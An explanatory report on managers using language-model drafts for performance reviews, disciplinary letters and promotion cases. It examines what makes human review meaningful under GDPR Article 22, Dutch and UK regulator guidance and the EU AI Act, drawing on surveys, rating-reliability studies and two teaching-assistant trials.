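# What meaningful human review means when language models draft evaluations of workers

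## How language models came to draft evaluations of workers

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text they receive. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made them familiar to the public, and managers soon began using them to write about the people who report to them, a task many managers dislike. A model can turn a page of rough notes into a finished-looking performance review, disciplinary note or promotion recommendation in seconds. A person, usually the line manager, then reads, edits and signs the text.

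Most employers treat the manager's signature as what makes an evaluation human. The signature also matters legally, because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people made by machines alone. How meaningful the signature is depends on what the manager did before signing.

In this report, the *draft* is the text that a language model writes about a worker and that a person should check before it takes effect. The *reviewer* is the person who reads, edits and approves the draft. The *evidence record* is the material the draft should be based on, such as notes, figures, messages and earlier reviews.

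### What managers write and what follows from it

Performance reviews follow much the same outline everywhere, though procedures differ between countries and companies. The manager and worker agree on goals at the start of the year. At the end, the worker writes a self-assessment, colleagues send comments, and the manager writes a few paragraphs and usually picks a rating. In larger companies, managers then meet to compare ratings across teams, which HR departments call calibration. The rating affects the worker's raise and bonus. A poor rating can put the worker on a performance improvement plan, a written list of targets with a deadline. Workers who miss the targets are often dismissed.

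A disciplinary note responds to an event, such as a complaint or a run of late arrivals. Someone gathers the records, hears the worker's side, and writes down what happened, which rule it broke and what has to change. The note goes on file and the next one will cite it, so a careless sentence in a first warning can reappear in the letter of dismissal two years later, and again in court if the worker sues.

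In a promotion recommendation, the manager argues that the worker is ready for the next grade. Often a committee or a senior manager decides, and some of these people will never have worked with the worker, so they have little to rely on except the written case.

Managers did not evaluate workers especially well before language models arrived. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School pointed out in a Bloomberg story carried by Carrier Management (2025) that they forget things and give too much weight to the last few weeks of a year. They also resent the work. A former Dropbox manager called the process "exhausting" and "tedious" in Axios' *Managers, employees turn to ChatGPT to write performance reviews*, written a little over a year after ChatGPT became widely known. By October 2025, Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, was describing AI drafts to a conference in Riyadh as a way to rid staff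 of "greatly dreaded annual processes", according to Financial Planning's *Citi looks to AI to help bosses write performance reviews*.

### From prompt to signature

Drafting begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt normally combines an instruction, the headings of the company's form and some material about the worker. With an ordinary chatbot, the manager supplies the material by hand. Stephen Lytle, an HR executive at Evara Health, told Axios that he pastes in his own meeting notes, the person's self-evaluation and feedback from others, and then asks for an "effective evaluation". The marketing agency Seer Interactive reports in *Goodbye Performance Review Fatigue* that it built its own assistant and taught staff to give it praise from colleagues, voice notes, goals, documented feedback and notes of one-to-one meetings.

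Other tools fetch the material themselves. Before the model runs, software searches the company's systems for records linked to the worker and adds what it finds to the prompt. HRD's *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* mentions a growing number of platforms that pull data from the messaging service Slack, project trackers and systems that record goals. Somebody at the company chooses which systems the tool can reach, perhaps without much thought. Chrysanthos Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, wants employers to make this choice explicitly. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, would include project documents, meeting notes and design decisions, and exclude direct messages and casual conversation. If the tool cannot reach a record, the draft reads just as smoothly and gives no sign that anything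 is missing.

The model then fills in the headings and, if prompted, adds a rating or a recommendation. Because it produces likely text, it can include a plausible fact that nobody supplied. The job site Indeed gives the example of a draft that reports 25 days of absence for an employee who missed five, or for whom the data held no attendance figures. Lee Gonzales, a director of engineering at the coaching company BetterUp who drafts his reviews this way, warned Axios readers never to take a model's output as the truth.

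The manager then usually sees a block of text in an editing window. A manager who pasted in the notes has at least handled them, but when the tool did the searching, the manager may see only the draft unless the designers included links back to the records.

After the edits, the signed version goes into the HR system. Depending on how the employer has configured it, the tool may keep the prompt, the records it retrieved and the unedited draft, delete them after some months or never log them. Without the unedited draft, nobody can later work out what the manager changed. If the manager uses a public chatbot, an outside company also holds a copy of the material. HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?* reported a July 2026 survey of 399 managers by The Predictive Index, a firm that sells behavioural assessments, in which 44% admitted to entering employees' names or performance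 details into public AI tools. Only 45% of the organisations in the same survey had a formal written policy on AI in performance management, according to CIO Dive.

### Polishing, drafting from notes and drafting from company data

People say "using AI for reviews" to describe at least three different activities, which leave the manager with very different amounts of thinking to do.

In polishing, the manager forms an opinion and writes the review before asking the model to improve it. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described a careful version to HR Dive in which the manager removes the names, pastes the text into a secure internal model and asks whether it is fair, effective and well-judged in tone. Advisers whom the Wall Street Journal consulted prefer this use to generating a review from scratch, according to Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews,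 or undermine them*. However, Dellarocas points out that reviews that pass through a model drift towards the same fluent, confident tone, so a careful evaluation and a lazy one become hard to tell apart. Weaknesses in the manager's evidence are then harder to spot, though polishing has done nothing to fix them.

When a model drafts from notes, the manager supplies the facts and the model writes the prose. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) describes its own tool of this kind, PRIME, in *A Promise That Brings AI to Life Responsibly* (Grewal, Bedard and colleagues, 2025). PRIME turns notes from case leaders, the consultants who run client projects, into structured feedback that they then edit. JPMorgan's arrangement looks similar, with staff generating reviews from their own prompts, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*. The quality of the draft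 depends heavily on the notes. Gonzales takes copious notes all year and calls the model's output a bad first draft. Summers thinks it is more common to give the model a basic prompt and let it act as an "ignorant ghost-writer assistant", and the resulting review can sound authoritative but lack any example the worker could learn from.

Citi's tool, Citi Performance Assist, goes further by gathering information about the worker from the bank's systems and writing the first draft of the manager's evaluation. Patricia Gould, who heads pay and benefits at the bank, described it to HR Dive as a starting point and said managers are fully responsible for reviewing, adjusting and finalising the text. But a manager can open the draft before forming any view of the worker's year, and must then try to form an independent opinion after reading the model's account.

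Drafting evaluations with a language model has a real advantage, because a tool that can search all of a worker's output widens the evidence. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, described to Bloomberg two kinds of review he would feel bad about. In one, an AI reads everything the worker did and assigns a grade, and the manager reads out the script. In the other, a manager with a couple of hours to spare reads 2% of the work by hand and judges the whole year on that. Levick uses AI to summarise peer feedback and submitted work but keeps the opinion his own. Whether most managers would do the same with a finished draft in front of them is an empirical question that his good intentions don't settle.

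Some products go beyond drafting and supply the judgement themselves. The payroll company Rippling sells Talent Signal, which analyses a new employee's first 90 days of output, such as customer queries or code, and assigns one of three labels: "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". The manager responds with a thumbs up or a thumbs down and has hardly any text to edit.

### Who uses the tools

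Among employers that discuss the practice publicly, banks and consultancies were early adopters. Citi let staff with access to its AI tools draft their self-evaluations from June 2025 and gave managers a tool called Performance Assist that October. Workers can opt out of having their manager use it, and fewer than 1% have done so. Gould takes this as a sign that workers are comfortable with the tool, but it could equally mean that few want to object to software their manager uses. JPMorgan allows staff to use its in-house chatbot for reviews, with guidance against using it to decide scores, pay or promotion. The bank had 200,000 people on that system within eight months of its launch. Raconteur reports that IBM also has its own drafting tool.

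BCG has published the most numbers. Its staff write about 65,000 feedback forms a year, and the firm credits PRIME with saving 27,000 hours, or about 25 minutes a form. It built a separate assistant, ChatPDG, for its office functions, such as HR and marketing. Managers there reported saving an average of 80 minutes per review, and two-thirds of them thought their reviews had improved. Grewal and colleagues, who work for the firm, write that the saved time goes into coaching and longer conversations. That may be true, but managers also did some of their thinking about the worker while looking for the right sentence, and figures for hours saved don't separate time spent on wording from time spent thinking.

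Survey figures for the wider economy range from 2% to over 90%, mostly because the surveys asked different people about different things. SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, surveyed its panel in December 2025 (it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another) and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR, most often in recruiting. Small and midsize employers were more likely than the largest ones to use it in performance management. Business Report cites another SHRM finding that about 13% of organisations use AI in their reviews. The figure is smaller still for disciplinary work. An SHRM guide for employers reports that 2% of HR professionals use AI to turn the emails and notes from an employee-relations case into a timeline, and warns that a timeline that omits or misorders an event can distort the record.

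Surveys of managers report more AI use than surveys of HR professionals, because HR professionals know what their company has bought but are less likely to know what a manager does with a private ChatGPT account. In the most recent survey of managers, conducted by Headway and reported in October 2026 in TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. TechRadar calls this a small decline from 41% a year earlier, but the comparison is weak. The earlier figure comes from a different company's poll, the ZeroBounce survey of 1,000 US professionals behind TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*, and it counted managers who had used AI to draft or revise a review. In HubSpot's *Performance Review Playbook (+ AI Toolkit)*, 35% of roughly 300 marketers had used AI in their review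 process, though the respondents included workers who manage no one. HubSpot also gives the only figure here for polishing alone, reporting that 35% paste in a draft and ask the model to make it stronger or more specific. It does not make clear whether that is a share of all respondents or only of those who use AI.

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports an online poll of 1,342 US managers in June 2025. Of these managers, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of that group, or 61% of the sample, used it for decisions about their staff. Of that 61%, 77% used it to determine promotions (about 47% of all managers polled) and 64% to determine terminations (about 39%). Within the same 61%, 21% let AI make decisions without human input often or all the time.

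The larger difficulty is that the word "determine" is ambiguous. Resume Builder does not report how the managers used the tools, so the poll does not establish whether a model decided anything. A manager who corrected the grammar of a promotion case and a manager who asked ChatGPT whom to fire could both have given the same answer. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* made this point when the poll came out. The poll also does not establish whether anyone checked the output against records, or how many workers it affected. Even the figure for decisions without human input is hard to interpret, because nearly all the managers also said they were willing to step in when they disagreed with the AI. The respondents came from an online panel, and Resume Builder screened them for a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree, so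 they do not represent American managers in general.

Together, these surveys suggest that around a third of managers have used a language model for a review at least once, and that a considerably smaller share of employers have officially adopted one. None of the surveys gives a figure for drafting from company data, the use in which the manager has done the least thinking beforehand.

### A support engineer's review

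Suppose a manager receives draft evaluations of twelve direct reports at the end of the year. One is for a support engineer who hopes for promotion. According to the draft, the engineer missed three deadlines and "lacks ownership". It ends with a recommendation against promotion. In the evidence record, the engineer missed one deadline, and the client moved the other two. The engineer also took an approved medical leave that year, which the draft does not mention.

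The three missed deadlines are a *false fact*, which can appear in a draft without anyone having lied. A project tracker may hold only the original due date and the completion date, while the client's requests for more time are in somebody's email. The manager can catch this error by comparing the sentence with the records. "Lacks ownership" is an *unsupported inference*. No record directly contradicts it, so the manager has to ask whether the facts justify the phrase, and one late delivery does not. The missing medical leave is an *omission*. Companies often keep leave records separate from project data, for good privacy reasons, and a tool without access to them will describe the year as if the engineer had worked all of it. The manager has to remember the leave or look for it, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing.

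A conscientious manager might correct the number of late deliveries in a draft from three to one, feel that the checking is done, and leave in a judgement of character that now rests on a single late delivery. The promotion committee would see only the signed text.

A manager reviewing a draft may show what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong output, as when the manager signs the sentence about three missed deadlines. An *omission error* is failing to notice something the system left out, here the medical leave.

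*Anchoring* is the influence of a first number or statement on a later judgement. It can occur without a machine, and it can survive a careful edit. A manager who would have written "reliable, with one slip in March" may read "lacks ownership" in a draft, reject it as too harsh, and settle on "could show more ownership".

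## The view that an accountable manager's approval is enough

Managers signed text they had not written long before language models existed. HR departments supply templates and draft warning letters, but the manager is still seen as the one who dismisses the worker. Many employers see AI drafts the same way, as clerical help. The manager knows the worker, can change or delete any line, and signs the result. If the worker or a court asks for reasons, the manager has to give them. On this view, the decision is human because a manager who could have rejected the draft approved it.

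Levick, the Ramp executive, told Bloomberg in a story that Carrier Management carried that AI is "in there in every step" of his own reviews, but that the review is "fundamentally from me". Citi takes much the same position, that managers are fully responsible for the final text.

Responsibility also gives the manager a good reason to check the phrase "lacks ownership" before signing, because the manager will have to defend it to the support engineer in person. The employer has a motive too. Bloomberg Law's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) recommends human oversight as one of several steps for businesses that want to lower their chances of a discrimination suit.

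### JPMorgan's rules

JPMorgan's guidelines exemplify this view. According to Carrier Management, supervisors may use an internal chatbot to help write their reviews, but the bank warns them that it is "not a substitute for human judgment". They may not use AI to assign performance scores or to make pay or promotion decisions. HR Grapevine's *Robo-ratings* (2025) adds that staff should treat the generated text only as a starting point, and that whoever submits a review remains responsible for it. The bank declined to comment on the chatbot's launch, and neither report describes any check that managers follow the rules.

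The rules let the machine help with wording but not with judgement, and in practice the two are hard to separate. In the support engineer's case, the rules would forbid the draft's recommendation against promotion. They would not clearly forbid the phrase "lacks ownership", which could prevent the promotion just as easily.

A ban on machine scores also does not specify when the manager must choose the score. A manager who chooses a rating and then asks the model for text to explain it has made a judgement that the draft must fit. If the manager generates the text first, they choose the rating after reading the model's account of the year. Both managers have followed the rule, but the view that a manager's approval is enough is much more convincing in the first case.

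### How good managers' own ratings are

Supporters also argue that if managers evaluate people badly without help, a model's draft does not have to be very good to be an improvement.

Psychologists have studied this by collecting ratings of the same people from several raters and separating the variance, or spread, in the scores by source. If everyone marks Anna above Ben, that part of the variance probably reflects how the two perform. If one boss marks Anna high on everything and the other raters do not, that part comes from the boss.

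*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) examined ratings of two sets of managers, 2,350 in one and 2,142 in the other. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. In both sets, the raters' individual habits accounted for more than half of the variance in the ratings, while the performance of the managers being rated accounted for a quarter or less.

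Later researchers have disputed the details. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, argued that the statistical model in the 2000 study credited to performance some variance that came from the rater's position, since bosses and subordinates tend to see the same person differently. They attributed even less of the variance to performance. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, looked at supervisors alone, using data from UK employers. Their figure for a single supervisor's score is the closest to an ordinary review, which one manager writes and signs.

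| Ratings | Individual rater | Rater's position | Performance of the person rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scullen and colleagues, two data sets | 62% and 53% | Small | 21% and 25% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, all raters | 55% | 22% | About 10% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, bosses only, two data sets | 43% and 56% | 30% and 21% | 12% and 10% |
| Jackson and colleagues, one supervisor's score, manufacturing firm | 70% | Not applicable | About 29% |

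The individual rater is the largest source of variance in every row. Some of that variance may reflect what different supervisors see, rather than prejudice or carelessness. One may know a worker from client meetings and another from the warehouse, and both may be right. Jackson and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting a little over a third of the systematic rater variance as real information, a proportion they borrowed from assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates perform several exercises. This raised the reliability of overall scores, which combined two supervisors' ratings on average, from about .50 to as much as .69, still below the usual standard. A reliability of 1 would mean that other supervisors would reproduce the differences between workers exactly. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (2024) gives somewhat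 better figures for agreement between supervisors, .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others.

So the support engineer's rating would depend heavily on which manager the engineer had. Cappelli, the Wharton professor, thinks AI can often assess workers more objectively than a human manager can, and a tool that read every worker's record the same way would at least remove some of the differences between managers. It could also introduce its own biases, such as leniency, into everyone's ratings. A tool that drafts from the manager's notes would mostly restate the manager's view in better prose.

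Using this research to defend drafting has two problems. The studies measured scores, and JPMorgan leaves scoring to the manager, so its chatbot does not address the best-documented weakness. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to accountability, which relies on the manager's judgement to catch a bad draft. If that judgement is as unreliable as the ratings suggest, it is a weak safeguard. A supporter can fairly reply that checking a fact is easier than scoring a person. A manager with eccentric standards may still remember that the client moved two of the deadlines. The defence then depends on managers actually checking the draft.

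### Two trials with teaching assistants

Like managers, university teaching assistants judge someone's work and explain the judgement in writing. In two randomized trials, teaching assistants received AI drafts that they could edit or ignore.

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote two essays and revised each one after receiving comments, which made 1,366 essays in all. The assistants marked against a rubric, a detailed list of points an essay should cover. For each point, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met it and drafted a comment. The box for the final comment stayed empty until the assistant inserted the draft, chose a stock comment from earlier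 terms or wrote a new one. One group of assistants used this system for the first essay while the other had the same screen without the AI, and the groups swapped for the second.

Students whose assistants had the AI suggestions wrote better revisions, by half a standard deviation, which is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. However, these students did no better on a later test of the same material, and the assistants saved no time. The AI procedure that had judged the essays for the assistants also produced the quality scores, so part of the gain may reflect comments that steered students towards the procedure's criteria. When an expert marked 60 of the essays by hand, the marks matched the procedure's on 84.6% of the individual points.

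The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the other 11.3%. In interviews they said that they made up their own minds before consulting the AI. The figures fit that account, but also fit assistants clicking through most of the list and stopping when something looked odd. If the expert was right, the AI erred on roughly 15% of points, close to the share that the assistants reversed, but Lu and colleagues did not establish whether the assistants reversed the right ones. One assistant preferred an AI that was too strict, because if it wrongly passed a point, "I might skip over something".

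*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a machine learning course in which written comments were optional and had been rare. Eleven course assistants and 88 students took part. After grading an answer, an assistant clicked a button to confirm that the grading was done. A draft comment then appeared for about half of the answers to each question, chosen at random.

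The drafts raised the share of answers with a comment by 10.8 percentage points. Students found the comments similarly useful whether or not the assistant had seen a draft. As in Michigan, the assistants did not become measurably faster per character written. When they wrote a comment after seeing a draft, they used the draft about 60% of the time on the first homework but only 34% on the last.

Because the assistants graded the work before reading the draft, Mahinpei and colleagues could also ask whether the draft made an assistant doubt the grade. In 3.9% of cases the assistant would have given a lower grade after reading the draft, and several described drafts that included errors they had missed in the work. This is good evidence for the view, since these assistants used the draft as a second opinion on a judgement they had already made.

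The seven graduate assistants rated the drafts as less useful than the four undergraduates did, 2.79 against 3.25 out of 5. Yet they used the drafts in 82% of their comments, compared with 41% for the undergraduates, and stayed closer to the wording. There were few assistants and they marked different questions, so the gap may have another cause. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reviewers who use a draft think well of it.

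### What carries over to employment

Some of this probably applies to managers. People who can edit a draft often do, and a draft can prompt them to write something when they would otherwise have written nothing. A worker who normally gets two vague lines a year could benefit.

The results on time should worry employers more. Both research teams say assistants likely did not speed up because checking and adapting drafts took effort. But BCG reports that staff who drafted reviews with AI cut their writing time by 40%, according to HR Grapevine. The tasks differ, and BCG's consultants may have had more typing to save. Still, an employer that sees a large saving ought to find out whether staff are also doing less checking.

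Most of what made the trials go well is missing from a performance review. The students were receiving advice, and those in Michigan could revise their essays before the final grade. A worker cannot redo the year under review, and the review may already have affected a bonus by the time anyone notices a mistake. The assistants also had all the evidence they needed in the student's answer. The support engineer's manager has to know about emails from a client and a medical leave that are not on the screen.

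Clear rubrics mattered too. After the Michigan instructors made theirs more explicit, assistants changed fewer than one AI judgement per first draft, down from almost five. Few companies have defined "ownership" in that much detail. Nora Jenkins Townson, who runs an outsourced HR department for technology companies, told Bloomberg that managers "still have to sit and do the thinking" about what good performance means. The Michigan assistants had also earned top marks in the course, taken a term of training in giving feedback and met weekly to keep their marking consistent.

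The order of work also differed. Mahinpei and colleagues withheld the draft until after grading because the course instructors worried about over-reliance. In Michigan the AI's judgement was visible from the start, but the assistant still had to choose what to put in the empty box. Citi's tool gives the manager a complete first draft.

Neither trial included a group of students who received the AI's comments without human review. The trials therefore compare assistants who had drafts with assistants who did not. They do not measure how much the assistants' approval added to the drafts, which an employer relying on a manager's signature would need to know.

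### What a signature can prove

This view rests on the assumption that a manager who could have changed a text but didn't must have judged it acceptable. That is reasonable when managers write their own reviews, because it is hard to type "missed three deadlines" without thinking about deadlines. But when a language model has already written the sentence, a manager can leave it in without thinking about it.

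Some facts about a particular case would defeat the assumption. The manager may have approved twelve reviews in less time than it takes to read them, or joined the team in November and known nothing about most of the year. Some managers cannot open the records behind the draft. Others are formally allowed to edit freely but must justify every change to HR, so agreeing is the only convenient option. And if a manager signs a draft containing an error that a glance at the records would have exposed, it is hard to argue that the manager made a judgement on that point.

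Even conscientious managers can end up approving drafts without careful review, because a manager who has found nothing wrong in forty drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are beginning to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the AI is right most of the time. If the bank leaders are right, a manager's signature becomes weaker evidence of review as the tool improves.

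A manager can be accountable for an evaluation that nobody thought about. Employers probably should discipline managers who sign without reading, as a supporter of this view might argue, but that only determines who takes the blame. When Uber claimed to have had human reviewers, Dutch judges similarly asked what those people had contributed. Cappelli expects workers to wonder even about a favourable review, "It said I did a good job. Does the boss really think that?"

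## The view that review counts only under stated conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human approval exempted a decision, an employer could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Data protection regulators in the EU and the UK therefore count a review only if it meets certain conditions, and a signature alone is not enough. They wrote these conditions mostly with scores, flags and rankings in mind, so applying them to a few paragraphs of fluent prose about a colleague takes some interpretation.

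Some of the conditions concern the reviewer's position, such as whether the manager has the power, training and records needed to reject a draft. An employer can settle these once, with a policy and a training course. Others concern what the manager did with a particular draft, and no policy can guarantee that a manager with twelve reviews due on Friday thought about each one.

### The European guidelines of 2018

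The oldest test comes from the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities. It adopted guidelines on automated decisions, cited as WP251, in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The central passages also appear in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

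Under WP251, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's result without influencing it does not count as meaningful review. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks of using personal data in a given way) how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

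"All the relevant data" is a demanding standard for a drafted evaluation. The client's emails and the medical leave are relevant to the support engineer's year, but neither reached the draft. A manager who checks every sentence against the records the tool retrieved has therefore not met the condition. WP251 is much less demanding about the act of reviewing. It contains nothing on how long a review should take or whether the manager should look at the records before reading the machine's conclusion.

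### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, filled in many of these gaps with guidance that it put out for consultation in March 2025 and published in final form that July. According to its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), both versions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation text relies mainly on examples and questions for employers, and the authority warns against using it as a checklist because not every question fits every process.

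The part on people explains what a human should add. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day, so the conclusion is wrong even though the clock-in time is accurate. Reviewers should be free to bring in facts like this. Employers should also ask whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. This test would rule out the manager who joined the team in November and knows the engineer only from the draft.

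The part on technology and design covers what the reviewer sees and in what order. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens discusses automation bias and anchoring, and gives the example of a file already labelled "potential fraudster" when the reviewer opens it. "Lacks ownership" at the top of a draft evaluation is a milder label of the same kind. The authority also worries about the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject good output because a machine produced it. Changing a draft does not always improve it, for example when a manager deletes an accurate criticism of a favourite employee.

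The authority compares an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives a teacher data points from which to draw a conclusion. In its view, a person who only checks finished output generally contributes less, because the decision has essentially been made by then, though a thorough analysis can still be meaningful. Most drafting tools are more like the "slacker" algorithm, because they deliver a conclusion together with the prose supporting it. The authority sets no minimum time for a review, but it tells employers to look at how many decisions a reviewer handles each day and whether there are targets.

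Formal power to overrule the machine is not enough either. In another example, a manager receives an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the alert belongs to someone else, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. In a real case, Polish public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. According to a handbook they were given, the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* adds heavy workloads, thin training and unclear guidelines to the reasons. An HR department could easily produce the same result by logging edits to drafts and questioning only the managers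 who make a lot of them.

The Dutch authority's guidance on governance conflicts with the position of Citi and JPMorgan that the manager answers for the final text. The authority wants the organisation to keep ultimate responsibility, because a reviewer can otherwise take the blame for a badly designed tool or for the decision to use it. It expects employers to involve reviewers in the design, train them, and monitor whether their review works, including by planting misleading output to see whether they object.

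The Dutch text suits drafted evaluations better than WP251 does, mainly because it covers the order in which information is presented and how routine dulls reviewers' attention. Its weakness is that it sets no pass mark, so an employer could answer most of the questions well, give each manager four minutes per draft, and still claim to have followed the guidance.

### The UK draft

UK law since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained how it reads that phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, on which it consulted until 29 May. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, contains five criteria. The person should:

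- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- weigh the relevant information that the decision rests on.

The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply it to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. If an HR director carefully reads twenty of a company's four hundred drafts, the other 380 still depend entirely on what the managers responsible for them did. The employer should also record how the human was involved.

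A person has to be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and neither does merely entering the data it processes. A manager who types in a page of notes and signs whatever comes back has contributed facts, but under the ICO's approach, what matters is what the manager does between receiving the draft and signing it.

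The training criterion is hard to apply to language models because nobody can show a line manager why a model wrote "lacks ownership" rather than "was late once". It makes more sense as a requirement for practical knowledge. Managers would need to know which systems the tool searches, that it can state things no record contains, and that it gives no warning when a record is missing. The Dutch authority would add how often the tool makes mistakes, which an employer can tell its managers only if it has measured the error rate.

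| Condition | WP251 (2018) | Dutch consultation text (2025) | UK draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Power to overrule, without obstacles or fear of punishment | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Able to decide without the algorithm, with a general understanding of how it works | Trained and qualified to understand logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
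| Information | All relevant data | All relevant factors, including facts the algorithm lacks | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based |
| Timing | No fixed point | Before the final decision; a check on finished output alone is weaker | Before the decision applies to the person, while change is possible |
| Frequency | Routine approval without influence does not count | Employers should ask whether reviewers use discretion in every case | Every decision; spot checks do not suffice |
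| Records | Degree and stage of involvement, in the impact assessment | Written policy and impact assessment, plus monitoring of how often reviewers disagree | How the human was involved in the decision |

The UK draft is the strictest on frequency but arguably the loosest on information. The "data and factors on which the decision was based" could mean only what went into the draft evaluation. In the support engineer's case, that would exclude the medical leave, which was not in the tool's data. A manager could read everything the tool retrieved, satisfy the literal wording, and still approve an evaluation that treats the engineer as present all year. The ICO could still object because the list is non-exhaustive, but it would be safer to refer explicitly to facts missing from the system's data.

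### The support engineer's draft under these tests

Suppose the manager opens the project tracker, remembers the client's emails, and corrects the number of missed deadlines from three to one. The manager also softens "lacks ownership" to "could show more ownership", keeps the recommendation against promotion, and sends the text to the committee.

The manager had the authority to change the draft, did so before it took effect, and looked beyond the tool's own data. An auditor who saw the edits would probably conclude that a human had been involved. But the recommendation originally rested on three missed deadlines, and the manager changed the wording without asking whether the recommendation still made sense with only one. The ICO's first criterion requires assessment of the decision, which here is the recommendation, so on a strict reading the review falls short on the point that matters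 most to the engineer.

The committee does not fix this problem. Its members are human and have full authority to promote the engineer anyway, but they have only the signed text, so they cannot weigh client emails or a medical leave that nobody has mentioned. A second human reviewer adds little if they can see only the first reviewer's text.

The leave also raises a problem that the tests address less well. Health information has special protection under data protection law, so connecting the drafting tool to the leave system, the obvious remedy, could create a new breach. The Dutch authority accepts that a reviewer should not add certain facts. The manager probably does not need to mention the leave, only to avoid expecting twelve months of output from a shorter period of work. That requires someone who knows the reason for the gap and can leave it out of the text.

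### A lateness warning, with and without a draft

In one workplace example from the ICO, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, even though it relies on data that a machine collected.

The conclusion is reasonable because the machine only counts late arrivals. The HR manager can see the times, compare them with the rota and understand exactly why the flag appeared. Whether the lateness deserves a warning is still for the manager to decide. Even so, the example favours the employer. The HR manager reviews "that data", and the ICO does not mention asking the employee for an explanation. The Dutch warehouse worker with the dentist appointment could receive a warning after such a review.

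Suppose a language model is connected to the clock. When an employee reaches the limit, the model writes a warning letter and puts it in the HR manager's queue. The letter lists six late arrivals, describes them as a "persistent disregard for agreed working hours", refers to "previous conversations about punctuality" and warns that another instance may lead to dismissal.

The HR manager can do everything the ICO's manager did and confirm all six times against the clock, but that checks only the first part of the letter. The clock records provide no evidence of disregard, which is a claim about the employee's attitude. They do not show conversations either, and there may not have been any. The threat of dismissal depends on the company's disciplinary policy and how it handled similar cases. The more carefully the manager checks the times, the more reliable the rest of the letter is likely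 to seem.

The letter also makes a warning the default. In the ICO's example, someone has to decide to issue one, but with the letter already in the queue, a manager who just clicks through issues a warning. A manager who thinks an informal chat would be enough has to discard a finished document.

A model can write the letter in some cases. If the HR manager looks at the clock data, hears the employee's side, decides on a first written warning and only then asks for a draft, the ICO's reasoning still covers the decision to warn. The manager must check the wording, but the model had no part in choosing the outcome. If the model drafts the letter before the manager decides, the manager would have to consider afresh both the warning and each claim that goes beyond the clock data. A record showing only that "HR reviewed attendance data" would be the same in both cases.

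### The EU AI Act and the exemption for minor tasks

Under data protection law, a meaningful human review can mean that a decision no longer counts as solely automated, but it does not stop a tool from counting as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include those intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect this classification, because it does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk classification.

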